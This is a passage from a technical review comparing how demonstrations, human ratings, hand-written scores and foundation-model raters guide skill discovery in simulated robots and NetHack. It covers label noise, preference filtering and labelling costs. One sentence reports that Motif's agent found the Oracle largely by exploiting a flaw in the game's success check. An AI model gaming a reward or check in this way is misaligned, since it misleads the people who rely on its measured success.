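With cosine distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Two embeddings at right angles are 1 apart, but a description exactly halfway between them is only 0.29 from each, so the route through it is 0.59 long. Dividing the route into ten equal steps shortens it to 0.12. To address the theoretical problem, Rho and colleagues apply the limit only to successive states and prove that this implies a consistent distance between all states. But under that distance, a description that changes gradually allows less movement on the map than one that changes suddenly. In practice, LGSD rounds states to a coarse grid so that it can store and reuse GPT-4's answers,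 which also makes the descriptions change in jumps.

LGSD followed the prompts in the simpler tests. Depending on which of four prompts was used, the Ant learned to explore only the north, south, east or west half of the floor. In a demonstration with four objects on a table, a robot arm learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. Knowing which objects are edible takes general knowledge that the state doesn't contain, so this example is a better argument for using a language model than any rule about angles or coordinates.

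In the main comparison, a cube started as far as possible from a robot arm. Over 200 randomly chosen skills, LGSD's arm moved the cube an average of 0.5 metres, five times as far as the best of five unguided methods, and in more directions. The prompt may explain much of this advantage. It told GPT-4 to describe the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube had moved, and then how far the cube had moved. A person had therefore divided the task into reaching and pushing, much as someone might when writing a reward by hand. The unguided methods received the full state with no hint about which parts mattered.

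LGSD also lets a user select a skill by describing the state it should reach. During training, another network learns to predict the skill vector z from the description of a state the skill reached. A user can then write "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]" and get a skill that pushes the cube there, without specifying where the arm should end up.

LGSD depends on exact state information. The program that writes the sentences needs the true positions of the arm and the objects, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. LGSD therefore works when the cheetah receives its state as 18 numbers, but not when it receives images. Rho and colleagues suggest using vision-language models instead, and comparing whole trajectories rather than single states.

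### From single images to whole movements

Yang and colleagues name the same weakness in FoG, which scores states one at a time and so can miss how the agent does something. A single image of a cheetah with its legs extended doesn't show whether it is running forward, running backward or about to fall. A humanoid that carries a glass jerkily may look fine in every frame. Yang and colleagues propose scoring sequences of states, but FoG does not do this.

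In their 2026 paper on learning from games, Rho and colleagues applied LGSD's distance to video. They recorded each skill at five frames per second, had Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash describe what the robot was doing, and measured how much the descriptions differed between skills. By this measure, skills learned from games were about twice as varied as those of the best unguided method on two robots and 28% more varied on a robot arm. But they used the descriptions to evaluate finished skills, not to train them. A set of skills can also differ greatly in meaning without including anything people want.

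Researchers who train robots on specific tasks have developed such scores further. *TOPReward* (2026) scores how strongly the video up to each moment suggests that the robot has carried out its instruction. It computes the score from the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its next words, because a model that follows a video well may still be bad at writing down a precise number. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes three kinds of score, which compare the current image with an earlier one, place the current image in one of eleven stages of progress, or report whether the task is complete. *Robometer* (2026) trains one model to predict progress and success after each frame and also to choose the better of two videos.

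Accuracy is still a problem with newer and larger models. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots and found that even leading ones were much less reliable with some robots and scenes than with others. The most accurate overall was a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, given extra training in scoring robots. In both simulated and real experiments, more accurate scores led to better learning, and small errors could noticeably harm it.

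According to *D&A* (2026), models given the whole video tend to treat the recorded attempt as a success, and so report progress in attempts that fail. With a simple prompt, leading models do little more than detect whether the task was finished. *D&A* reduces both problems by having the model write a definition of complete success before scoring. The paper reports that this method, which uses only prompts, matches or beats models with extra training.

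These scorers measure progress towards finishing a named task, but many intentions in skill discovery, such as keeping a cheetah from rolling, have no end point. FoG could still use a video model to judge whether the cheetah ran smoothly over the last 20 steps. Every step in the clip would then share one score, including any good steps before a fall. As with Hussonnois and colleagues' L-shaped paths, the agent would also need information about its recent past, since identical states could receive different rewards depending on how the agent reached them.

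## Foundation models as raters, with and without human labels

In HaSD, a person chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour. A foundation model can also make such comparisons, and a reward model can learn from them as it would from a person's. The methods below train agents for one task or game rather than a whole set of skills, but HaSD needs only a preference label for each pair, so in principle a foundation model could supply its labels too.

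Foundation models also seem better at comparing than at scoring. According to Müller and Kudenko's summary, reward models trained on a foundation model's preferences worked best in tests by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, but were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

### Comparing messages in NetHack

In *MOTIF*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare events in NetHack. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short text message, such as "The door opens." or a report that the player has hit a newt. These messages gave the team ready-made descriptions of events.

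The team drew 500,000 pairs of messages from recorded games. For each pair, they asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message showed better play. Llama 2 wrote out background on NetHack and an analysis of both messages, then chose the first, the second or neither.

A reward model r learned from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, with single messages in place of segments. For a definite choice, the loss is −log P of the chosen message. For "neither", it is

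−½ log P[m₁ ≻ m₂] − ½ log P[m₂ ≻ m₁].

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives each message a 50% chance of being preferred, and it rises to 1.20 when the chances are 90% and 10%. Training on a "neither" label therefore moves the rewards of the two messages closer together.

When message m appears during play, the agent receives

r(m) / N(m)ᶜ if r(m) is at least a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise,

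where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game and c is a constant. With c = 1, the tenth opening of a door earns a tenth of what the first one did, so the agent gains little by opening and closing the same door. The threshold removes small rewards, which are more likely to be noise.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did even better. Two harder tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, even with a standard bonus for novelty, while Motif made significant progress without using the task reward. Motif also reported about 30% success at finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, but the agent succeeded largely by exploiting a flaw in how the game checks for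 success.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Motif works because Llama 2 favours events that usually lead to progress. Opening a door is worth nothing in itself, but a player who knows the game expects new rooms behind it. The agent is rewarded for opening the door, so it doesn't have to discover by chance that doing so leads to progress.

Motif depends more on the game's score than its main result suggests. Llama 2 never saw the score, but the recorded games came from agents trained for up to a billion steps to maximise it, which affected which events Llama 2 could compare. For a robot without a task reward, the recordings would have to come from another source, perhaps METRA's unguided skills.

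### What the rater has to know

A rater needs knowledge of the game to judge play. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B about NetHack, it correctly answered that the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and starts again from nothing after dying. FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller model from Google, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

Those two models differ in training as well as size. A cleaner test used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as raters to train agents to reach the third level. The agents succeeded more often with a larger rater.

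A person can also supply knowledge in the prompt. Motif's standard prompt included a hint that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs were good. Motif played well without this hint but scored higher with it. Other sentences in the prompt steered the agent towards particular behaviours. Compared with the prompt without the hint, a sentence favouring gold led to 106% more gold, one favouring combat to 150% more kills, and one favouring descent to 17% more descents. This produces distinct behaviours, as skill discovery does, but a person has to think of each one and train a separate agent for it.

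The prompt's exact wording can matter too. A second prompt with nearly the same meaning did not significantly change the game score but led to a completely different strategy for finding the Oracle. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) similarly reports that vision-language reward models can give the same robot recording different rewards when someone rephrases the instruction.

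### Comparing two pictures

A simulated cheetah doesn't produce text describing what it is doing, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model compare images. The model receives two camera images and a goal such as "to open the drawer". It first describes both images and how they differ with respect to the goal. In response to a second prompt, it then picks the image that is closer to the goal. If it reports no difference, the method discards the pair.

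The reward model learns to score single images from these answers, and PEBBLE trains the agent on the scores. New pairs come from the agent's experience throughout training, so the labels continue to reflect its current behaviour, whereas Motif collected all its labels in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks. They used Google's Gemini-Pro for six of them and OpenAI's GPT-4V for folding cloth, which Gemini-Pro was poor at judging. For comparison, they trained agents on labels computed from each task's hand-written reward.

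| Task | Maximum number of comparisons | Result against labels from the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10,000 | Matched |
| Open a drawer | 20,000 | Matched |
| Push a ball into a goal | 20,000 | Matched |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 20,000 | Better |
| Straighten a rope | 12,000 | Matched |
| Move a glass of water without spilling | 12,000 | Matched |
| Fold a cloth diagonally | 500 | Worse |

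Limits on the use of GPT-4V kept the cloth task to only 500 labels, so each mistake has a larger effect. For the cube, Wang and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward was at fault. It gives the robot credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it into a hole, while the model's labels depended only on how close the cube was to the hole.

On every task, the model gave more correct labels than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues plot its accuracy against the difference in progress between the two images, but don't give an overall percentage. The model made fewer mistakes and was undecided less often when the difference was larger, much as Mu and colleagues found with people.

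In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues asked the models to score single images from 0 to 1. Agents trained on those scores did worse on all seven tasks than agents trained on comparisons. Most of the scores for the drawer task were 0, so the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison of two images that both show failure can still identify the one where the drawer is slightly further out. Agents trained with rewards based on CLIP's similarity scores solved only the pole-balancing task.

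To make the pictures easier to judge in the three tasks with a robot arm and a rigid object, the researchers made the arm invisible, adjusted the camera and started the gripper close to the object. Hiding the robot makes sense when only the object matters, but it wouldn't help with a cheetah that shouldn't roll, because there the model has to judge the robot's posture.

### Short sequences and no reward model

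Like FoG, RL-VLM-F judges single images and can miss how something moves. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave Gemini three images from each clip, one each from the beginning, middle and end. Their method, PLARE, also trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a reward model.

To do this, PLARE judges a clip by how likely the policy would be to take the actions in it. For a clip σ, it computes

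S(σ) = Σₜ γᵗ c log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where c is a constant, and it minimises

−log [ exp(S(σ⁺)) / ( exp(S(σ⁺)) + exp(λS(σ⁻)) ) ],

where σ⁺ is the clip that Gemini preferred, σ⁻ is the other one and λ is another constant. With λ = 1, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability, with S in place of the summed rewards. Training raises it by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other.

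PLARE's agent learns only from stored recordings, which include the actions, and does not practise. In the simulated tests, about half of the 2,500 recorded episodes for each task were successful. PLARE can therefore pick out good behaviour already in the recordings, while a skill-discovery agent has to discover it through its own practice.

| Method | Average success on four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|
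| Copying all the recordings | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F, adapted to stored recordings | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's training method with true labels | 78.3% |

Luu and colleagues gave PLARE and RL-VLM-F the same labels, so the difference between them comes from how the policy learned and doesn't show that three images are better than one. They also chose PLARE's dropout rate separately for each task. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. With one rate for all four tasks, PLARE's average would have been 68.7%, still well ahead.

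Between 69% and 81% of Gemini's labels were correct, depending on the task. Accuracy alone doesn't predict how much the wrong labels reduce success, evidently because some do much more harm than others. About 70% of the labels were correct in each of two tasks, opening a drawer and sweeping a cube into a hole. Compared with true labels, Gemini's labels lowered success from 87% to 85% on the drawer task, but from 84% to 66% on the sweeping task.

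PLARE also had the highest success rate on a real robot arm that had to lift a banana and open a drawer, although each method had only ten attempts per task.

Another way to get better labels is to train the rater. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used programmed robots to make videos in which the robot completes the task, stops halfway or moves at random. They knew how good each video was from how they had made it, so nobody had to label any pairs. The rater was also trained to prefer a video of the requested task to a video of any other task, and to rate two videos of the wrong task as equally good.

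On four tasks (pressing a button and closing a door, a drawer and a tap), between 93% and 100% of VLP's labels agreed with labels from a program. This is far higher than PLARE's agreement, but the tasks and clips were different. VLP also needs a program that can already perform each of its training tasks, and such a program is in effect a source of demonstrations. VLP is meant to generalise to new tasks, but a rater trained on robot arms may be poor at judging how a cheetah should run.

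### Learning from labels that are often wrong

Müller and Kudenko wanted a rater small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They tested two freely available models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. For each task, they took 100 images from successful runs and asked the models about every pair in both orders, which made 10,000 questions.

| Task | Model | Correct labels | Answers choosing the second image |
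|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 59% | 81% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 55% | 94% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 49% | 89% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 48% | 93% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75% | 40% |
| Turn on a stove burner | Qwen3-VL | 70% | 41% |
| Turn on a light | Qwen3-VL | 60% | 56% |

Always choosing the second image would be correct 49.5% of the time, so Ovis2's labels for the door and the drawer were useless overall. For the window, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000. If it had picked the same image in both orders, it would have chosen the first image exactly once per pair, so it was consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images. It contradicted itself on the other 87% or more when the images changed places.

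This bias toward the second image weakens the reward model but doesn't consistently favor particular images. The rater sees each pair in random order, so each image appears second about half the time. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove most of the problem, but would take twice as many queries.

Müller and Kudenko instead reduce the harm from wrong labels by using the reward model as the potential in potential-based shaping. In one test on the door task, they reversed correct labels at random. The agent learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct, and it still learned to open the door when all of them were wrong. When they added RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

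This tolerance depends on a correct task reward, which skill discovery doesn't have.

### Sending the uncertain labels to people

If there is no task reward to correct the agent, a person may have to correct the labels it learns from. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combines many labels from a model with a small number from people. Its method, PrefVLM, uses LIV, a 2023 model that resembles CLIP but was designed for robot control. LIV scores how well each image in a 50-step segment matches a description of the task, and PrefVLM labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

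PrefVLM decides whether to trust a label by checking it against the reward model. If the reward model gives LIV's choice a probability p, the disagreement between them is −ln p. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, when LIV's label is treated as certain. PrefVLM compares the disagreement with two thresholds. The upper one is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which corresponds to a p of one in a thousand. The lower one changes during training and is more lenient at first. This table assumes it is 1.5.

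| Probability of LIV's choice under the reward model | Disagreement | What PrefVLM does with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | Keeps it |
| 5% | 3.0 | Treats it as uncertain and may ask a person |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | Reverses it |

PrefVLM sends people a random selection of the uncertain pairs, limited to 5% of each batch. The first 250 human labels are an exception, because PrefVLM uses them at the start to train both LIV and the reward model. In the main experiments, people provided 1,000 labels out of a maximum of 30,000.

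The human labels also improve the rater. Ghosh and colleagues leave LIV unchanged and add two small networks, one after its image embedding and one after its text embedding. They train these networks on the human labels and on an inverse dynamics task, which is to predict the action taken between two successive images. The inverse dynamics task needs no human labels because the agent records its own actions. Without this task, the success rate rose at first and later fell. They attribute this to the human labels describing the clumsy behaviour of early training, so that a rater trained on them alone works poorly once the agent improves.

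On five simulated robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. Having people label the uncertain pairs contributed to this. When they labelled random pairs instead, the method still did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, but worse than the full version.

The saving was larger when the rater had already adapted to a similar task. After learning from closing a door, PrefVLM needed 500 labels for closing a drawer to do as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000, a saving of 75%. It saved the same share when it moved from closing a window to opening one. These figures leave out the labels for the first task. If that task took the usual 1,000, PrefVLM needed 1,500 labels for both tasks and PEBBLE needed 4,000, a saving of about 63%.

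Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether people or a program gave the "human" labels. If a program did, as is common in experiments with PEBBLE, the labels probably contained few mistakes, and the savings might be smaller with real people than these figures.

### Why the filter failed without people

Ghosh and colleagues also tried PrefVLM's filter without any human labels. LIV's labels alone had produced no meaningful success, and filtering them hardly helped. They report that the filter amplified the errors.

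Filtering could make LIV's labels less accurate because the reward model that checks them has learned from them. Suppose that LIV gives a high score whenever the gripper covers the door handle, whether or not the door is open. The reward model learns to do the same. When LIV repeats the mistake, the reward model's prediction matches the label, and the filter keeps it. When LIV correctly ranks an open door above a covered handle, the reward model's prediction contradicts the label. The filter then sets the correct label aside as uncertain or, if the contradiction is strong enough, reverses it. The remaining labels are more consistent than before but more often wrong.

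The filter comes from research on noisy data, where networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise individual errors later. A label that still has a high loss after early training is therefore suspect. This works when errors are scattered, but not when the rater keeps making the same error, because the network learns that error early as a general pattern. Human labels help because they come from a separate source, and because PrefVLM uses them to retrain LIV as well as the reward model.

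Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the rater needs at least some human feedback, which is fair for LIV but too broad for foundation models in general. RL-VLM-F had already taught a simulated arm to open a drawer without human labels, using a much more capable rater, though with easier pictures. PLARE later used no human labels either, although it had recordings of successful attempts to learn from.

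### How well current models judge robots

More recently, *RoboReward* reported that vision-language models are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at similar work with images or text. *Robometer* tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, by having it compare the final frames of two recordings, as RL-VLM-F does. Robometer's trained model was 27% more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the recordings differed in quality and 32% more accurate when they showed different tasks. However, Robometer's model saw the whole recordings, which may explain part of its advantage. A larger general model might also narrow the gap.

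*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example of how such models fail. A robot told to put an onion into a pot left the onion on the table and moved an egg to the pot. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but two versions of Qwen3-VL and RoboReward's specially trained 8-billion-parameter model all gave the attempt a 5. The example was chosen to show the advantage of the paper's own model, so it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is.

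Choosing better questions can make up for some of this weakness. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SPEAR* that vision-language models often decline to answer when two clips are hard to tell apart. Their method asks only about pairs that are both informative and easy to distinguish, much as Mu and colleagues did for human raters. It also starts the agent with a model-generated reward, before there are enough preferences to learn from. The method averaged 88.9% success on simulated robot-arm tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with, and learned three tasks entirely on a real robot. Future raters may also answer richer questions. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, listed in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), has a model rank several clips at once. A ranking of four clips has 24 possible outcomes, compared with two for a pair.

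Nobody appears to have repeated PrefVLM's test without human labels using a 2026 model. SPEAR's results make it more likely that a newer model would work without them, at least for moving objects with a robot arm. But a better rater would not fix the filter's weakness. A model that accepts an egg in place of an onion will probably do so every time, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn the same error.

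## Direct comparisons of the sources of guidance

Few experiments compare the sources of guidance with each other. Kim and colleagues compared demonstrations with hand-written rewards when they introduced DoDont. Yang and colleagues added a foundation model to that comparison, and Luan and colleagues compared their sparse ratings with methods designed for demonstrations.

### Seven agents learn to move a cheetah

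Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained seven kinds of agent on the camera-based cheetah, each with three random seeds and the same number of training steps. The cheetah had to learn varied ways of moving without flipping over.

| Guidance | Episodes with flips | State coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (METRA) | Over 70% | High |
| Demonstrations (DoDont) | Over 35% | High |
| Demonstrations relabelled by CLIP | About 50% | High |
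| Hand-written score | Few, according to the main text | Low, according to the main text |
| CLIP's scores alone | Few | Low |
| CLIP's scores multiplying METRA's reward (FoG) | Fewest | High |

The seventh agent used the unguided method LSD and hardly moved.

A cheetah that barely moves has few chances to flip, so flipping is best compared among the four agents with high coverage. Of these, the FoG agent flipped least, and the DoDont agent flipped about half as often as the unguided one. FoG's skills were also easier to reuse. A controller trained to reach random goals by choosing a new skill every 50 steps learned fastest with FoG's skills. The controller's reward did not depend on posture, so this advantage did not come from a penalty for flipping.

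The result for the hand-written score is unclear. Yang and colleagues write in the main text that the agent guided by this score hardly moved and rarely flipped, but in the caption to the same results they list it among the agents that explored widely and flipped often.

The agent guided only by CLIP's scores had no diversity reward and learned just one skill, so its coverage would have been low even if the scores had been perfect.

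The team relabelled the demonstrations by scoring each frame with CLIP and moving frames between the wanted and unwanted sets to match the scores. They estimate that the new labels were around 70% accurate and blame the errors for the poor result. But FoG also relied on CLIP and did best. One difference is that a mistake in FoG affects only the image CLIP is scoring and the next one, while a classifier trained on wrong labels carries the error over to every image it classifies. The classifier trained on the original labels had also failed, because it relied on the colour of the floor, and relabelling the same few clips would not reliably prevent that.

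The 70% figure may also be too low. An unwanted clip can begin with the cheetah still upright, and CLIP would be right to move those frames to the wanted set. If the team treated each clip's original label as the truth, they counted such corrections as errors.

### Where a hand-written score did better

Yang and colleagues tested keeping the cheetah out of the right side and the Quadruped out of the bottom-left area. The hand-written score, which was 1 in the safe area and 0 elsewhere, did best. It kept the cheetah out of the forbidden area completely, while FoG gave it only a strong preference for the safe side. DoDont also succeeded on the Quadruped, though not on the cheetah.

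Yang and colleagues accept that DoDont with expert-level demonstrations, or a perfect hand-written score, could outperform FoG. They argue that FoG is most useful when neither is easy to get, which they say is generally the case.

Their flipping test is weak evidence for that last claim. Its hand-written score was a running reward minus a flipping reward, a formula from Kim and colleagues, who had already found that it worked badly on the cheetah. A simpler choice would have been the 90-degree rule that a chatbot wrote for FoG's other cheetah, whose state is a list of numbers. The team could have tested this rule on the camera-based cheetah, because the angle is available from the simulator even when the agent sees only images.

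Luan and colleagues used a hand-written score based on the 90-degree threshold for a cheetah that receives numerical observations. All the ground that cheetah covered counted as safe. The hand-written entry in the flipping test therefore seems to have done badly because of its formula, not because flipping is hard to define.

### Whether the test was fair to demonstrations

The FoG experiments used no human demonstrations. DoDont's eight clips came from FoG agents, the same method it was being compared against. This helped DoDont in one way, since it got clips of a capable cheetah without anyone having to find or train another one. But the experiment therefore tests how well a classifier can pass on what eight clips show, and does not measure how good a human expert's demonstrations would be.

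Yang and colleagues also used different inputs from the original tests of how the cheetah moves, in which the agent received numbers and the classifier received images with a plain floor. They gave both the agent and the classifier images with the coloured floor, reasoning that FoG needs only these images and that all methods should have the same inputs.

Whether that is fair depends on the question. Identical inputs are the right test for someone whose robot has one camera and no other sensors, and DoDont's failure is a real drawback in that case. But the test is misleading for someone who wants to know whether demonstrations are a worse source of guidance than a foundation model, because a plain floor might have changed the result. The comparison does show one advantage of CLIP, which cannot pick up a coincidence between posture and floor colour from the eight clips because it isn't trained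 on them.

DoDont failed to keep the cheetah out of an area when Yang and colleagues tested it, but succeeded when Kim and colleagues ran that test. Both groups used images for the agent and the classifier, so different inputs do not explain the failure. Yang and colleagues report that their classifier could tell going left from going right but was unsure about the first states of an episode, and they suspect that this hurt early exploration.

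That explanation seems incomplete. Every episode starts in the same place, so the opening frames of wanted and unwanted clips look much alike, and a good classifier should give them intermediate scores. Kim and colleagues' classifier presumably did too, and with their settings an intermediate score leaves METRA's reward unchanged. The cause could instead be the particular clips or the classifier's training, for which Yang and colleagues wrote their own code. With three seeds, it could also be chance.

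### What the ten judges decided

To test the "twisted" humanoid, Yang and colleagues picked ten skills at random from FoG and ten from METRA and paired the videos at random. Ten judges chose which robot in each pair looked more twisted, as opposed to stretched, and they picked FoG's 90% of the time. In a second test, in which the humanoid hung from a string, judges chose which robot had more of a running posture and picked FoG's 70% of the time.

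The second figure is hard to interpret because the team describes it both as a share of participants and as a share of choices. If seven of ten people preferred FoG, guessing would produce a result at least that good 17% of the time. If people picked FoG in 70 of 100 separate choices, guessing is a very unlikely explanation. The twisting result is stronger on either reading, since guessing would lead at least nine of ten people to prefer FoG only about 1% of the time.

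The judges compared FoG only with unguided METRA, which wasn't trained to favour twisted postures. "Twisted" and "stretched" were also the words in the descriptions that CLIP used during training. The result therefore shows that CLIP's guidance changed the humanoid's posture in a way people recognise, but not whether demonstrations or human ratings would have done better, because the judges saw no agent trained with either. They also had to pick one video from each pair, so their answers don't show whether they would have called FoG's humanoid twisted if they had seen it alone.

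### COLLIE against a classifier without demonstrations

Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE on ten tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the safe coverage (safe patches of ground reached minus unsafe ones) for six of the tasks. The last column shows results for a version of COLLIE that uses an ideal hand-made score instead of labels.

| Task | COLLIE's labels | Unguided METRA | DoDont, adapted | COLLIE | Ideal score |
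|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | 40 | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | 40 | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 40 | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Cheetah, stay on the right | 40 | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Quadruped with images, go north | 100 | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid with images, avoid four holes | 100 | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

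A program supplied all the labels behind these figures, marking a segment as bad if any state in it broke the task's rule. People did the labeling only in the small trial with the Ant and the circle, where the result was almost the same.

COLLIE scored higher than the adapted DoDont on all six tasks, but only two of the gaps are convincing. On the circle task, most of the adapted DoDont's coverage was outside the circle. On the cheetah task, the gap of 19 is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 4 and 10). For the Quadruped, the gap is 13 and both standard deviations are above 40. Luan and colleagues treat the ideal score as an upper limit, but COLLIE exceeded it on three tasks, which also suggests that small differences here mean little.

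Luan and colleagues were interested in cases where nobody has expert recordings, so their adapted DoDont used no demonstrations. At regular intervals, they took two runs from the agent's own practice and retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. They adapted DDG, an older demonstration method, in the same way, and it scored lower than the adapted DoDont on all six tasks.

Both methods in this comparison therefore learned from judgements of the agent's own behaviour. One trained a classifier on whole runs, and the other looked up the nearest graded state on METRA's map. The second seems better when labels are few, at least on the circle task. The experiment does not test whether 40 ratings are more useful than eight good demonstrations, because DoDont did not receive its usual clips.

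The COLLIE paper does not test any method based on pairwise preferences either, so no measured results compare COLLIE with HaSD or the earlier CDP. Its objection that people struggle to compare similar segments is plausible, but a direct test would have been easy to set up, since the program that graded segments could also have compared them.

### When one number hides the damage

Unguided METRA had the highest safe coverage on the Ant task with four holes, apart from the ideal score, but only about 75% of the patches it reached were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. Calculated from these averages, the counts are roughly 1,780 safe and 600 unsafe patches for METRA, and about 1,280 safe and 130 unsafe patches for COLLIE. METRA scored higher because each extra safe patch offsets an extra unsafe one in this measure, a trade-off that would be unacceptable for a robot that could fall into a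 hole.

The share of safe patches can be misleading in the opposite direction. DIAYN, an unguided method, scored 100% on the same task by barely leaving its starting point.

Luan and colleagues also tested the Ant's skills on a new reward, which gave points for staying alive and for moving and subtracted 20 points for being in an unsafe area. COLLIE had the best single skill on all three versions of this test, which matters more than the average to someone who can choose which skill to use. They write that COLLIE also had the highest average on every version, but their own results contradict this. On the circle task, COLLIE's skills averaged −913, behind those of three other methods. DIAYN's skills had the highest average, 210, but an Ant that stands still for 200 steps gets about 200 points for staying alive.

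### An indirect comparison of labels with a written rule

No experiment includes both FoG and COLLIE, but their results can be connected on one task. In both papers, a cheetah with numeric observations must not flip, and Luan and colleagues' ideal score is close to the rule that a chatbot wrote for FoG. Training with the ideal score gave a safe coverage of 210, and COLLIE reached 216 with 40 labels, so 40 labels were apparently about as good as the written rule on this task.

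But the measure barely separates good agents from bad ones. Unguided METRA scored 187 on this task, even though Yang and colleagues found that it rolled more than half the time on the same kind of cheetah. The measure probably misses much of the rolling because it counts patches of ground, and a cheetah can roll often and still cross most patches upright at some point.

The same approach casts further doubt on DoDont's failure in the FoG experiments. Three teams used a DoDont classifier to try to keep a cheetah on one side of its starting point. This worked for Kim and colleagues and mostly worked for Luan and colleagues, even without demonstrations, but failed for Yang and colleagues.

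### Each team tested its own method

DoDont did well in the paper that introduced it and worse in the two papers that introduced its competitors. Each comparison was run by people who had designed one of the methods in it, which could favor their method even without bad faith. Yang and colleagues tried several values of α for FoG, and Luan and colleagues tried several settings for how gradually COLLIE's guidance takes effect, but neither team reports a similar search for DoDont. Designers also tend to test their method on the problem it was made for, such as learning from images alone in one case and without expert recordings in the other.

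No independent study appears to compare demonstrations, human ratings and a foundation model on the same tasks and measure the human time each takes. Ghosh and colleagues come fairly close with PrefVLM, comparing a mixture of model and human labels with human labels alone. But they evaluate their own method, count labels instead of minutes, and include no demonstrations.

A study comparing the sources of guidance would need to hold the learning method fixed. Every agent could use METRA with the multiplied reward and the same observations, so that only the source of w differed. The study should also run each source a second time in the set-up its designers recommend, to help show whether a poor result comes from the source or from an unsuitable configuration. It should include a hand-written score too, because that did well at keeping robots out of an area.

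The comparison would limit the time people have to produce guidance to one hour for one group and eight hours for another. They could spend it recording clips, rating behaviour, writing and revising descriptions, or writing a formula. The limit would include time spent finding a demonstrator, making failed recordings and checking the results. The participants should not be the researchers. Several people should use each source, because one person's prompt or clips may be much better than another's.

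The study would test three intentions that cover much of the range: staying out of an area, not flipping, and holding a posture, such as "twisted", that nobody has put into a formula. People who had not supplied any guidance would then watch videos of the resulting behaviours without knowing which source had guided them, and judge whether each behaviour was acceptable and which of two was better. The study would report coverage and unwanted behaviour separately, because a combined score could hide a poor result on either one.

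Four sources, three intentions, two time budgets and ten people for each combination would require 240 training runs and 1,080 hours of human work, not counting the second runs and the judging. Yang and colleagues report that a run takes at most a day on their hardware, so a well-equipped laboratory could handle the computing. The formula would probably prove best within minutes when the intention is to stay out of an area. The twisted humanoid would be a more informative test, because the formula has no initial advantage there and any of the other three sources could plausibly do best.

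## What each source of guidance costs

The argument for using a foundation model is largely that it costs less. Yang and colleagues object to demonstrations partly because they can be expensive, and Ghosh and colleagues designed PrefVLM to reduce the high cost of human feedback. But human feedback can also be cheap. On a small task, an hour of rating may cost about as much as the computing a foundation model adds.

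### How long a rating takes

HaSD used 1,400 comparisons, which its own team gave in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. SRSD used 400 category labels, which the same team gave in 12 sessions of 1.5 minutes, or one every 2.7 seconds. A comparison shows two pictures and a category label only one, so naming a category took about as long as looking at a second picture. If category labels save a rater time, it is because SRSD needs fewer of them.

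Most raters would be slower than the ones in this study, who had designed the experiments. The task was also simple, steering a point around a flat room, and each picture showed a whole path at a glance. Hussonnois and colleagues used still pictures because they could answer faster that way, and they suggest short videos for more complex behaviour. Videos would take longer to judge, because a rater has to watch the whole clip to see, for example, a cheetah roll.

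A rough estimate for video adds the viewing time to the time per answer. The table assumes that a rater watches the two clips in a comparison one after the other. Playing them side by side would save some of that time.

| Length of each clip | 1,400 comparisons | 400 category labels |
|---|---|---|
| Still picture | 1 hour | 18 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 2.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 4.9 hours | 51 minutes |
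| 10 seconds | 8.8 hours | 85 minutes |

The number of labels matters even more than the length of the clips. COLLIE's 40 grades would take about five minutes with five-second clips.

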